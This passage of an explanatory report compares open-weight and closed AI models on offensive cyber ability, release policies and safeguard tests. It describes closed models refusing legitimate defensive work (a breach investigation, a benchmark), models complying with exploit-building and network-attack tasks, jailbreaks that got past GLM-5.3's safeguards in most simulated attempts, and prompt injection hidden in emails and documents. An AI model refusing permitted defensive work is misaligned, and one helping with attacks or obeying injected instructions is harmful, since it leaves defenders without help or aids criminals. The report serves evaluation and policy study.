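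Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in finding that a free competitor is dangerous, but that finding also makes its own Mythos Preview look less exceptional. Other evidence supports the finding. Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is close to CAISI's score for Mythos Preview, and an October entry in *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its findings, describes GLM-5.3 building working exploits for the Firefox browser.

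CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which would put it ahead of Kimi K3.

By Anthropic's own measurements, its forecast was about three months too slow. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months, or late November at the earliest. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios, planned to hold back the weights for two weeks.

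Axios also reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for this work by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, which may explain how it overtook Kimi K3 so quickly. The Decoder's *kimi k3 trails frontier us models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If those answers mostly covered general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned less about security. This is a guess based on an allegation, but GLM-5.3's performance suggests that a developer's choice of training can matter as much as how advanced its models are overall.

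### Attacks with many steps

A working exploit gets an attacker through one weak point. To reach the valuable data in a company's network, the attacker usually has to move through several machines, and the attack may fail at any of them. Evaluators test this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where experts have deliberately planted flaws.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours to complete. Each model starts with access to the network and gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7 and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble maintaining a long plan.

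According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, while the most capable closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three runs out of ten, and that GPT-5.5 soon followed with two. By the time Kimi K3 was tested, the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven runs out of ten.

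Ten runs are too few to tell whether a model that succeeded three times is more reliable than one that succeeded once. A model with a 30% success rate would succeed at most once in ten runs about 15% of the time. But ten runs are enough to show that Kimi K3 was less reliable than the models that succeeded six or seven times, and the large difference in average steps supports this.

Irregular, which caught GLM-5.3 using remembered code, has a similar test with 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model must choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. Pogorelec reported that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, which Irregular called its strongest result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had made only partial progress when Irregular tested it on open-ended work. "At least once" can mean a single success in many tries, so the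 result doesn't show how reliably GLM-5.3 can complete these scenarios.

Neither test resembles an attack on a well-run company. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure a path to the goal exists. But many organisations have small, weakly defended networks, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack such networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

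### How to work out a capability lag

To estimate a capability lag, evaluators give open-weight and closed models the same test. They then find the closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one and count the time between the two releases. AISI used this method with two kinds of test for its July estimate.

One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, exploiting them and breaking codes. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need:

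| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Epoch AI lists 5 February 2026 as the release date of both closed models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

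AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges, where it got only as far as Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 204 days (6.7 months) before GLM-5.2's weights came out. Together, the two results give AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

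DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the newer range of four to seven months only on the short tasks, where it matched Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. On The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from nearly seven months earlier that was not among the best at security even then, so its lag on long attacks was more than seven months. The range describes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, and a typical open-weight model may well be further behind.

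AISI has more confidence in its results on the short tasks than on the ranges, because it has many short tasks and only a few ranges. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

This table ends with a newer AISI comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The lags are based on release dates. For open-weight models, that means the day the weights came out, or the planned day for GLM-5.3.

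| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5.0 |
| CAISI, several cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Anthropic, exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4.7 |
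| AISI, newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4.9 |

### Combining many tests into one scale

CAISI and Epoch AI combine results from many tests before comparing models. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to score school exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model, so CAISI can compare two models even if they didn't take all the same tests.

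On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points means that a model's odds of solving a task are ten times as high. The difference in points between two models is therefore:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(odds of the stronger model ÷ odds of the weaker model)

The capture-the-flag results give a rough example. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the challenges, so its odds of solving one were 70.5 to 29.5, or about 2.4. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, which gives odds of about 0.65. The ratio of the two odds is 3.7, which the formula converts to a difference of about 227 points. CAISI's actual calculation uses individual tasks from several tests, but the scale works the same way.

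Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability. The lag was shorter on general ability. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate, published in *open weights vs closed weights models* in October 2025, was three months.

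### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones by more in security than in general. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite, since it trailed by about four months on cyber tests and six months on all tests combined. Both can be right because they cover different models and different tests. For instance, CAISI's general score includes a private programming test on which GLM-5.2 did poorly. Lags also vary between individual skills. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

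The meaning of a lag given in months also depends on the date it is counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from October gives March or April, when Mythos Preview came out, which would broadly match Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 is close to that model. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August gives January or February, when Opus 4.6 was among the best, which would put GLM-5.3 well below Mythos Preview.

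The lag also depends on what counts as matching a closed model. If one complete run of The Last Ones is enough, Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview 111 days (3.6 months) after Mythos Preview was announced. But Kimi K3 succeeded once and Mythos Preview three times, and by then other closed models could complete it most of the time. The date of the first success may matter to an attacker who needs only one, but an estimate of general ability should use the average across runs.

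Some tests are too easy to reveal a lag. On a science test that CAISI uses, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, but on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. Cheng and colleagues found in April that no existing public exploit test was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview properly. Ho likewise found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that results near the maximum hid differences that newer exploit tests showed. Evaluators who rely on older tests will therefore tend to underestimate the lag.

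Even a correct lag in months does not measure how much better the closed models are. Since January 2026, the average gap on Epoch AI's general index has been eight points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, although the average lag was only four months. Ability improves in jumps, so a lag of a few months matters more when a jump falls within it.

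By July, AISI had matched GLM-5.2 to closed models from February and November, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought large improvements in April. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar improvements. In September, GLM-5.3's exploit results suggested that they would, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since provided further evidence on long attacks.

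### What each solved task costs

In AISI's tests, open-weight models cost much less per task than the older closed models they matched. The costs in this table cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

| Pair of models | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

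These were probably the easier tasks, since neither model ever failed them. On a harder task, the user also pays for the failures:

average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If Opus 4.5 always solved some harder task for $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per attempt, DeepSeek V4-Pro would still be cheaper per solution as long as it succeeded more than once in 45 attempts. GLM-5.2 would have to succeed in at least two of every five attempts to be cheaper than an Opus 4.6 that never failed.

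The saving depends on knowing which attempt worked. That is easy to tell when a program visibly crashes or a secret turns up, and harder when a person has to read every answer. A low price also doesn't help with a task that the model never solves. DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs on The Last Ones were very cheap, but the model rarely got far enough for the saving to matter much.

An open-weight model that is five months behind may be more attractive than a better closed one to someone who wants to search a thousand programs for vulnerabilities, whether to repair or attack them, because it costs much less.

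### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier in December 2026

AISI published its first test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) describes one of them, Doing Life, as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. Both models had the same harness and tools. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot AI had released it, through a hosted service.

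Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close but did not succeed. These differences are too small to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead, but the results support AISI's description of the two as comparable. AISI also concluded that open-weight models' lag behind closed ones had stayed broadly the same since July. Both kinds of model had improved in the meantime, so anyone could now download a model with abilities that only closed models had in the spring.

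Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If each of the seven failed attempts on Doing Life cost the same, the average cost per success was closer to $140, still much less than a skilled person would charge for the same work.

Moonshot AI said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable in this area (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without a test of the model before the cut, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference this made, but it evidently did not keep the model below the level of Mythos 5.

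Mythos 5 was among the best closed models in June but no longer was by December. Neither it nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI had reported the week before that two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into it. As on The Last Ones, no human defenders were trying to stop the models.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a similar date, between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This assumes that the lag stays the same and that a developer capable of building such a model decides to publish its weights.

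## How do developers differ in what their models refuse and who may use them?

Anthropic and OpenAI let only registered organisations use their models that are best at exploiting software flaws. Z.ai at first restricted GLM-5.3 in a similar way, but published its weights two weeks later for anyone to download. Moonshot AI removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that every user would get a less dangerous model. Outside China, Meta and Mistral also publish weights, but by mid-2025 they had disclosed very little about their safety testing. Whether a developer publishes its weights seems to explain more of these differences than its nationality does, but no single factor explains them all.

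### Anthropic and OpenAI

Suppose a maintainer of Shelfmark, the library program, wants proof that the renewal bug exposes readers' addresses and asks Fable 5 to write an exploit. The request looks like a thief's, so the classifiers may pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. The maintainer loses little by this when looking for flaws, since Opus 4.8 is less than six points behind on CyberGym, but loses much more when building exploits. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, gave Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5 on ExploitBench as 78.0%, about twice what CAISI measured for Opus 4.8.

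A maintainer whose employer has passed Anthropic's vetting can use Mythos 5 instead. Vetting eases the dual-use problem because an organisation's identity is easier to check than the purpose behind a request. But it suits a bank's security team better than the two or three volunteers who maintain a small program and may not belong to any organisation.

Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview to gain time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues explain that the company expected other developers to match the model eventually, so it gave trusted defenders access first, through Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3 has now come close to Mythos Preview, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public gains defenders less time than it did in April, but the same reasoning still applies to stronger models.

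OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI offers its general models to the public with system-level safeguards.

Such safeguards can also block defenders. Axios reported that when the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, leading US models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

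### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop exploits over many steps. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai said these measures would still allow bug fixing, security teaching and authorised testing. It also promised a trusted access programme that would limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users.

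Z.ai first gave the model to a small group of launch partners, which Axios described as selected security partners working in controlled environments. Z.ai invited applications from organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology, judging by a third party's copy of the application form, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*. Z.ai soon opened the hosted model to other customers, who by late August could use it with a subscription costing as little as $18 a month.

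Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that this was the first case Wagner knew of in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

### What the two-week review tested

Z.ai said at launch that it needed the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. According to ifeng's report on *GLM-5.3*, Zixuan Li of Z.ai later called the work an additional and comprehensive safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. None of these accounts names a test, a standard the model had to meet or a change Z.ai made as a result. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the capability tests in detail but does not mention the review.

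The card's scores for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August, before the review. Either the review left the model's hacking ability unchanged, or Z.ai did not measure it again. Z.ai may still have improved the model's refusals, which these tests don't cover. Any improvement was limited, though, because Fasano and colleagues later got round the safeguards with simple techniques in at least 64% of attempts in simulated tests. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, a German report on the release, concluded that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

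The two-week review was separate from earlier field tests of Z.ai's models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists the partners in those tests, who included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech. The tests produced the findings in the disclosure ledger that Z.ai opened at launch, so they came before the review. They measured how well the models find flaws, not whether the models refuse to help someone steal.

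Accounts of the release date differ by three days. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a later article from the site that described the ledger, puts the release on 25 August, ahead of schedule. KIberblick and ifeng, both writing on 29 August, give the 28th, and ifeng was relaying Z.ai's announcement from the evening before. The 28th is therefore better supported, and a release on that date makes the delay exactly 14 days. Z.ai may have created the download page on the 25th and opened it to the public later, but that is a guess.

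Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks but handled the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash differently. People had already been trying Flash under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. On 27 August, Z.ai revealed the model's identity and released its weights at the same time, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The larger model's weights came out a day later. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of GLM-5.3.

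### What GLM-5.3's licence requires

Flash, like GLM-5.2, has the MIT licence. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which is close to MIT and lets people modify, fine-tune and sell the model. It adds one condition for companies that sell access to the model or fine-tuning of it as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze, the condition exempts products that build the model into a particular feature and services that only pass requests to another host.

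GLM-5.3's threshold is 500 times the one in Kimi K3's licence, and very few companies are large enough to meet it. Those that are probably have their own security staff and filters. A small host needs no review, even if it has neither. The condition also doesn't apply to anyone who runs the model privately, whether to defend systems or to attack them.

Criminals might ignore a model's licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that developers often have little power to enforce their terms. It cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

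Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public, Axios reported. This also undermines the promise of trusted access, because although Z.ai can still vet users of its own service, since 28 August people have been able to use the model elsewhere without vetting.

### Moonshot AI's cut to the training data

Moonshot AI announced on 24 October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, according to Baptista (2026), *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and from the simulated environments where the model practised tasks. The company wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, according to InternetUA's summary of Reuters' reporting, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

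In Moonshot AI's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the released model scored 81%, while a version without this treatment scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the treatment doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved about four in five tasks. It also remained better at this work than its predecessor.

The company said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would raise the limit of what any AI can do in cybersecurity. That is a modest aim as long as closed models are ahead, because an open-weight model could meet it and still be better at hacking than every other model people can download.

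Two months earlier, Z.ai had instead trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, then relied on refusals and screening to keep the resulting skill from criminals. The advantage of Moonshot AI's method is that it limits this skill in every copy of the model from the start, including copies on private servers. But the limit also applies to every user, so Shelfmark's maintainers get the same weakened model as the thief.

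The table compares the four developers' arrangements.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: general and restricted models | Z.ai: GLM-5.3 | Moonshot AI: Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on hacking help | Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8 | Safeguards on general models | Training to reject malicious tasks | Less cybersecurity data in training |
| Protection around the hosted model | Classifiers; traffic kept for 30 days | System-level safeguards | Request screening and monitoring on Z.ai's service | Depends on the host |
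| Who gets more | Vetted organisations, through Mythos 5 | Registered organisations | Security partners at first; verified users on Z.ai's service | Everyone gets the same weights |
| Known tests | Its own tests of exploit building | Its own tests, including ExploitGym | Public cyber tests; a two-week review with few details published | An internal test with and without the cut |
| What a downloaded copy keeps | No public weights | No public weights for these models | Refusal training, which the owner can alter | The effects of the data cut |

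### The *Beyond the Binary* survey

Özcan and colleagues finished their report in July 2025, before any of these models came out. They found no common standard for deciding when a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model. In a 2024 assessment, their think tank had found robust safety procedures at some companies and no structured framework at others, and they concluded that later assessments supported this finding.

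Meta and Mistral are their main examples. Meta had a safety framework and had updated it, but it published the weights of its most advanced models without releasing an assessment of them against that framework. The framework did not commit Meta to releasing one. Mistral had published a framework for moderating what users send to a model, without further tests of what its models could do. People who download the weights are protected by such moderation only if they set it up themselves.

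Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They add that outsiders cannot verify whether a company follows its own framework or whether the framework works. Outsiders faced much the same problem with Z.ai's two-week review a year later.

A survey of published documents can miss thorough testing because a company may keep the results to itself. The same is true of a count in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026). Of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, only nine (about 1%) had a public risk assessment before launch. Many of the 857 may have been small models or minor updates that posed little risk. The figure also can't show that Chinese developers are unusual without a similar count for other countries.

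### Business models and openness

Closed developers charge for access to their models, so vetting customers and filtering requests fit easily into their business. A company that publishes its weights gives up some of that income, usually in the hope of wide adoption. Chinese developers chose this strategy while trying to catch up. Many first built on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, so they were partly following an American example. Tech Policy Press notes that Alibaba's Qwen models later brought Chinese technology into workplaces around the world. Lawfare argues that open release has so far made sense for both Chinese companies and their government.

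This is a good explanation for why Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Because both companies sell a hosted service and publish their weights, it does not explain why Z.ai trained its model to find flaws while Moonshot AI removed the relevant data.

The developers prefer to explain their choices by their views on openness. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not control those tools. Anthropic argues that trusted defenders need a head start. Each view matches what the company sells, so it is hard to tell how much the view affects the policy. Moonshot AI also believes that open weights help more organisations check their software, but it still chose to make its model worse at checking software.

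### Law and government pressure

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, before US export controls led to the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls therefore can't explain why Anthropic restricts its strongest models.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Chinese officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press concludes from this that the officials saw no unacceptable risk in releasing them.

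China's government has since shown more concern. By early July, the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The options included barring public release. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reported that officials were considering export restrictions or licences for both closed and open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation suggests that Beijing may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models. In October, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting the export of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically.

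Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights the month after the July talks became public, and Moonshot AI announced its data cut about a week after the October proposal. Both companies gave safety as their reason, but they may well have also been trying to head off stricter rules. Moonshot AI must have started removing data before it trained the final model, so the October proposal is unlikely to have prompted the cut. The July talks are a more plausible cause. The dates and the companies' statements aren't enough to determine how much the government's attention mattered.

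The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to put safeguards in place before release, since they can do little monitoring afterwards. Özcan and colleagues, whose report found Mistral's published safety practices thin, also wrote that the company had reportedly committed to the code. The final version of the code had only just come out when they wrote, so it was too early to expect any effect.

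### Capacity for testing

A serious cyber test requires specialists, computing power and realistic targets, which a small developer may not have. This could explain Mistral's limited published testing, but Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, didn't publish an assessment either. Two universities and several security companies helped Z.ai with its field tests, yet it has disclosed little about its safety review. Because the evidence concerns what companies publish, it is hard to tell whether they lack capacity or willingness.

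Even a well-resourced company may not know what to test. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that industry-wide confusion about how to measure AI risk was slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks.

### Nationality

Just Security, a law and policy forum, published an article arguing that Chinese models' safeguards are consistently weak. The article's example is a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

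Nationality poorly explains the large difference in that test. Z.ai and Moonshot AI are both based in Beijing but made opposite decisions about training their models to hack. American developers of open-weight models also differ. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models for worst-case misuse before publishing them, while Meta released no assessment of its own models. Most of the leading closed models are American and most of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, so comparing the two countries can easily become a comparison of closed and open models.

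## How is safeguard strength tested, and what have the tests found?

Evaluators test safeguards by asking a model for help that a criminal might want and recording whether it refuses. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused to build exploits when the request didn't state one. Other evaluators met few refusals from open-weight models, and Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of its simulated tests. Anthropic's own Claude models blocked far more attempts. But the closed models usually had external filters and the open-weight models did not, so the results are better evidence of what the public can get from each model than of how well its developer trained it. Evaluators have published much less about how often safeguards block defenders.

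### Thirty openly malicious requests

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 includes two tests of safeguards. One uses 30 requests that state a malicious or unauthorised purpose, each sent as a single message to which the model replies once. The requests cover planning attacks, writing exploits and other attack code, sabotage, and evading common defences. Because the purpose is always clear, the model should refuse them all.

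CAISI uses AI graders to measure the compliance rate, which is the share of requests that a model fulfils instead of refusing. Because a model can agree to help and then write something vague or useless, CAISI also measures the percentage of relevant keywords that appear in each reply. The keyword score indicates whether a reply covers the relevant topics, but not whether any code in it works.

CAISI then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request that get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. It tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public and reported the result of the most effective one for each model, which makes the test harder to pass than averaging all 30 would.

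GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. Even the most effective jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed. CAISI called the model "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks and potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

That is a better result than GLM-5.2's reputation would suggest, but the test may not predict how the model would respond to a new jailbreak, because a developer can train a model against jailbreaks that are already public. The sample is also so small that each request moves the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points. The test can distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that rarely does, but it is too coarse to rank two models with similar rates.

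### Ten long exploit-building tasks

In the other test, CAISI gave each model ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. The score is the average number of messages, out of a maximum of 300, that a model completes before the model or a filter around it blocks further work. A low score means the safeguards stopped the work early.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks. A model that refused 26% of such tasks would have only about a 5% chance of refusing none of ten, so GLM-5.2's true refusal rate on this kind of work is probably below a quarter and may well be zero.

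When a model does refuse, the average number of messages before the refusal can hide both variation between tasks and how much the model had already achieved. If safeguards stop a model at message 10 in five tasks and let it run to message 300 in the other five, the average is 155. A model that stops at message 155 in every task has the same average, but it gives every user about half of the allowed messages. A strong model might finish an exploit by then, while a weak one might have achieved nothing. Counting the ExploitBench capability flags a model earned before it was blocked would show how far it got.

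### Why GLM-5.2 refused the requests but not the tasks

Overt malice is easy to recognise. If someone tells a model that they want to steal the addresses of Shelfmark's readers, that statement is enough for the model to refuse, even if it understands nothing about the program.

A request for a working demonstration of Shelfmark's flaw does not show whether the person asking is malicious. It could come from a library's security officer who needs to convince a manager to install the update, or from a thief who wants to exploit the flaw before the update is installed. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing".

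It isn't obvious that GLM-5.2 did anything wrong in the long tasks. The flaws in ExploitBench have already been patched, the test harms no one, and security researchers do this work legitimately. A university team would find a refusal a nuisance. The 30 requests measure whether a model behaves correctly. The ten tasks measure how much dual-use help it gives, and people can reasonably disagree about how much it should give.

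The stated purpose may not fully explain the results, because CAISI's two tests also differ in length. GLM-5.2 may detect a harmful request in a short exchange but fail to detect it in a task with hundreds of steps. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to test long tasks with a stated malicious purpose and short requests with no stated purpose.

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI directed the model to attack a simulated company network, which looks more like a crime than building an exploit for an old browser flaw does. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack or trying to develop exploits. This suggests that safeguards can fail in long tasks even when the work is recognisably an attack. However, the evaluators did not say whether their instructions presented the attack as an authorised exercise, in which case helping would have been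 reasonable.

A model that scores well on the 30 requests offers some protection against careless or inexperienced people, who may well state their purpose. The score is much weaker evidence of protection against a professional thief who describes the work in neutral terms.

### What other evaluators found

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

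SaferAI found no refusals from GLM-5.2, while CAISI found that the model refused most malicious requests. The most likely explanation for the difference is that SaferAI gave the model technical work without declaring criminal intent, which would make its result consistent with CAISI's results on ten long tasks. It would be wrong to report either that GLM-5.2 "refuses nothing" or that it refuses most requests for help with hacking.

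The UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to measure their ability, and reported that its evaluations were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but this did not stop AISI from completing its tests. AISI did not publish a refusal rate because it was not studying safeguards. Its remark is best read as an observation from testers who would have noticed if refusals had seriously obstructed their work.

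Irregular's evaluation of GLM-5.2 gives weaker evidence. Irregular did not report how often the model refused, so the evaluation does not show that it never did. But the model solved three tasks that required several steps of exploitation, so any refusals did not stop it from doing a good deal of offensive work.

### Differences among open-weight models

Open-weight models vary a great deal in how well they resist manipulation. F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI security products, gives models a score for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. These are some of the scores for July 2026, where a higher number means more resistance:

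| Model | Open or closed | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 93.08 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight | 81.13 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Open-weight | 73.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 46.58 |

Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, is 12 points behind Claude Sonnet 5 but almost 35 points ahead of GLM-5.2. The scores cover harmful requests in general, so they can't show which of these models is strictest about cybersecurity, but they are evidence against treating open-weight models as a single group. F5 Labs concluded that whether a model is hosted or open-weight doesn't reliably predict its resistance, and that results changed from version to version and month to month.

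A model may also score well partly because it isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. In July, three Qwen3.5 models were among the ten best on another F5 Labs measure, which covers attacks on models that carry out long tasks. The smallest of the three, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 91.04, compared with 58 on the measure in the table. The three models' average performance on ordinary work was only 16.0% to 29.3%.

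GLM-5.2 did well on one related test. CAISI placed malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether a model acting as an office assistant would follow them. None of the 31 publicly available attacks it tried ever worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

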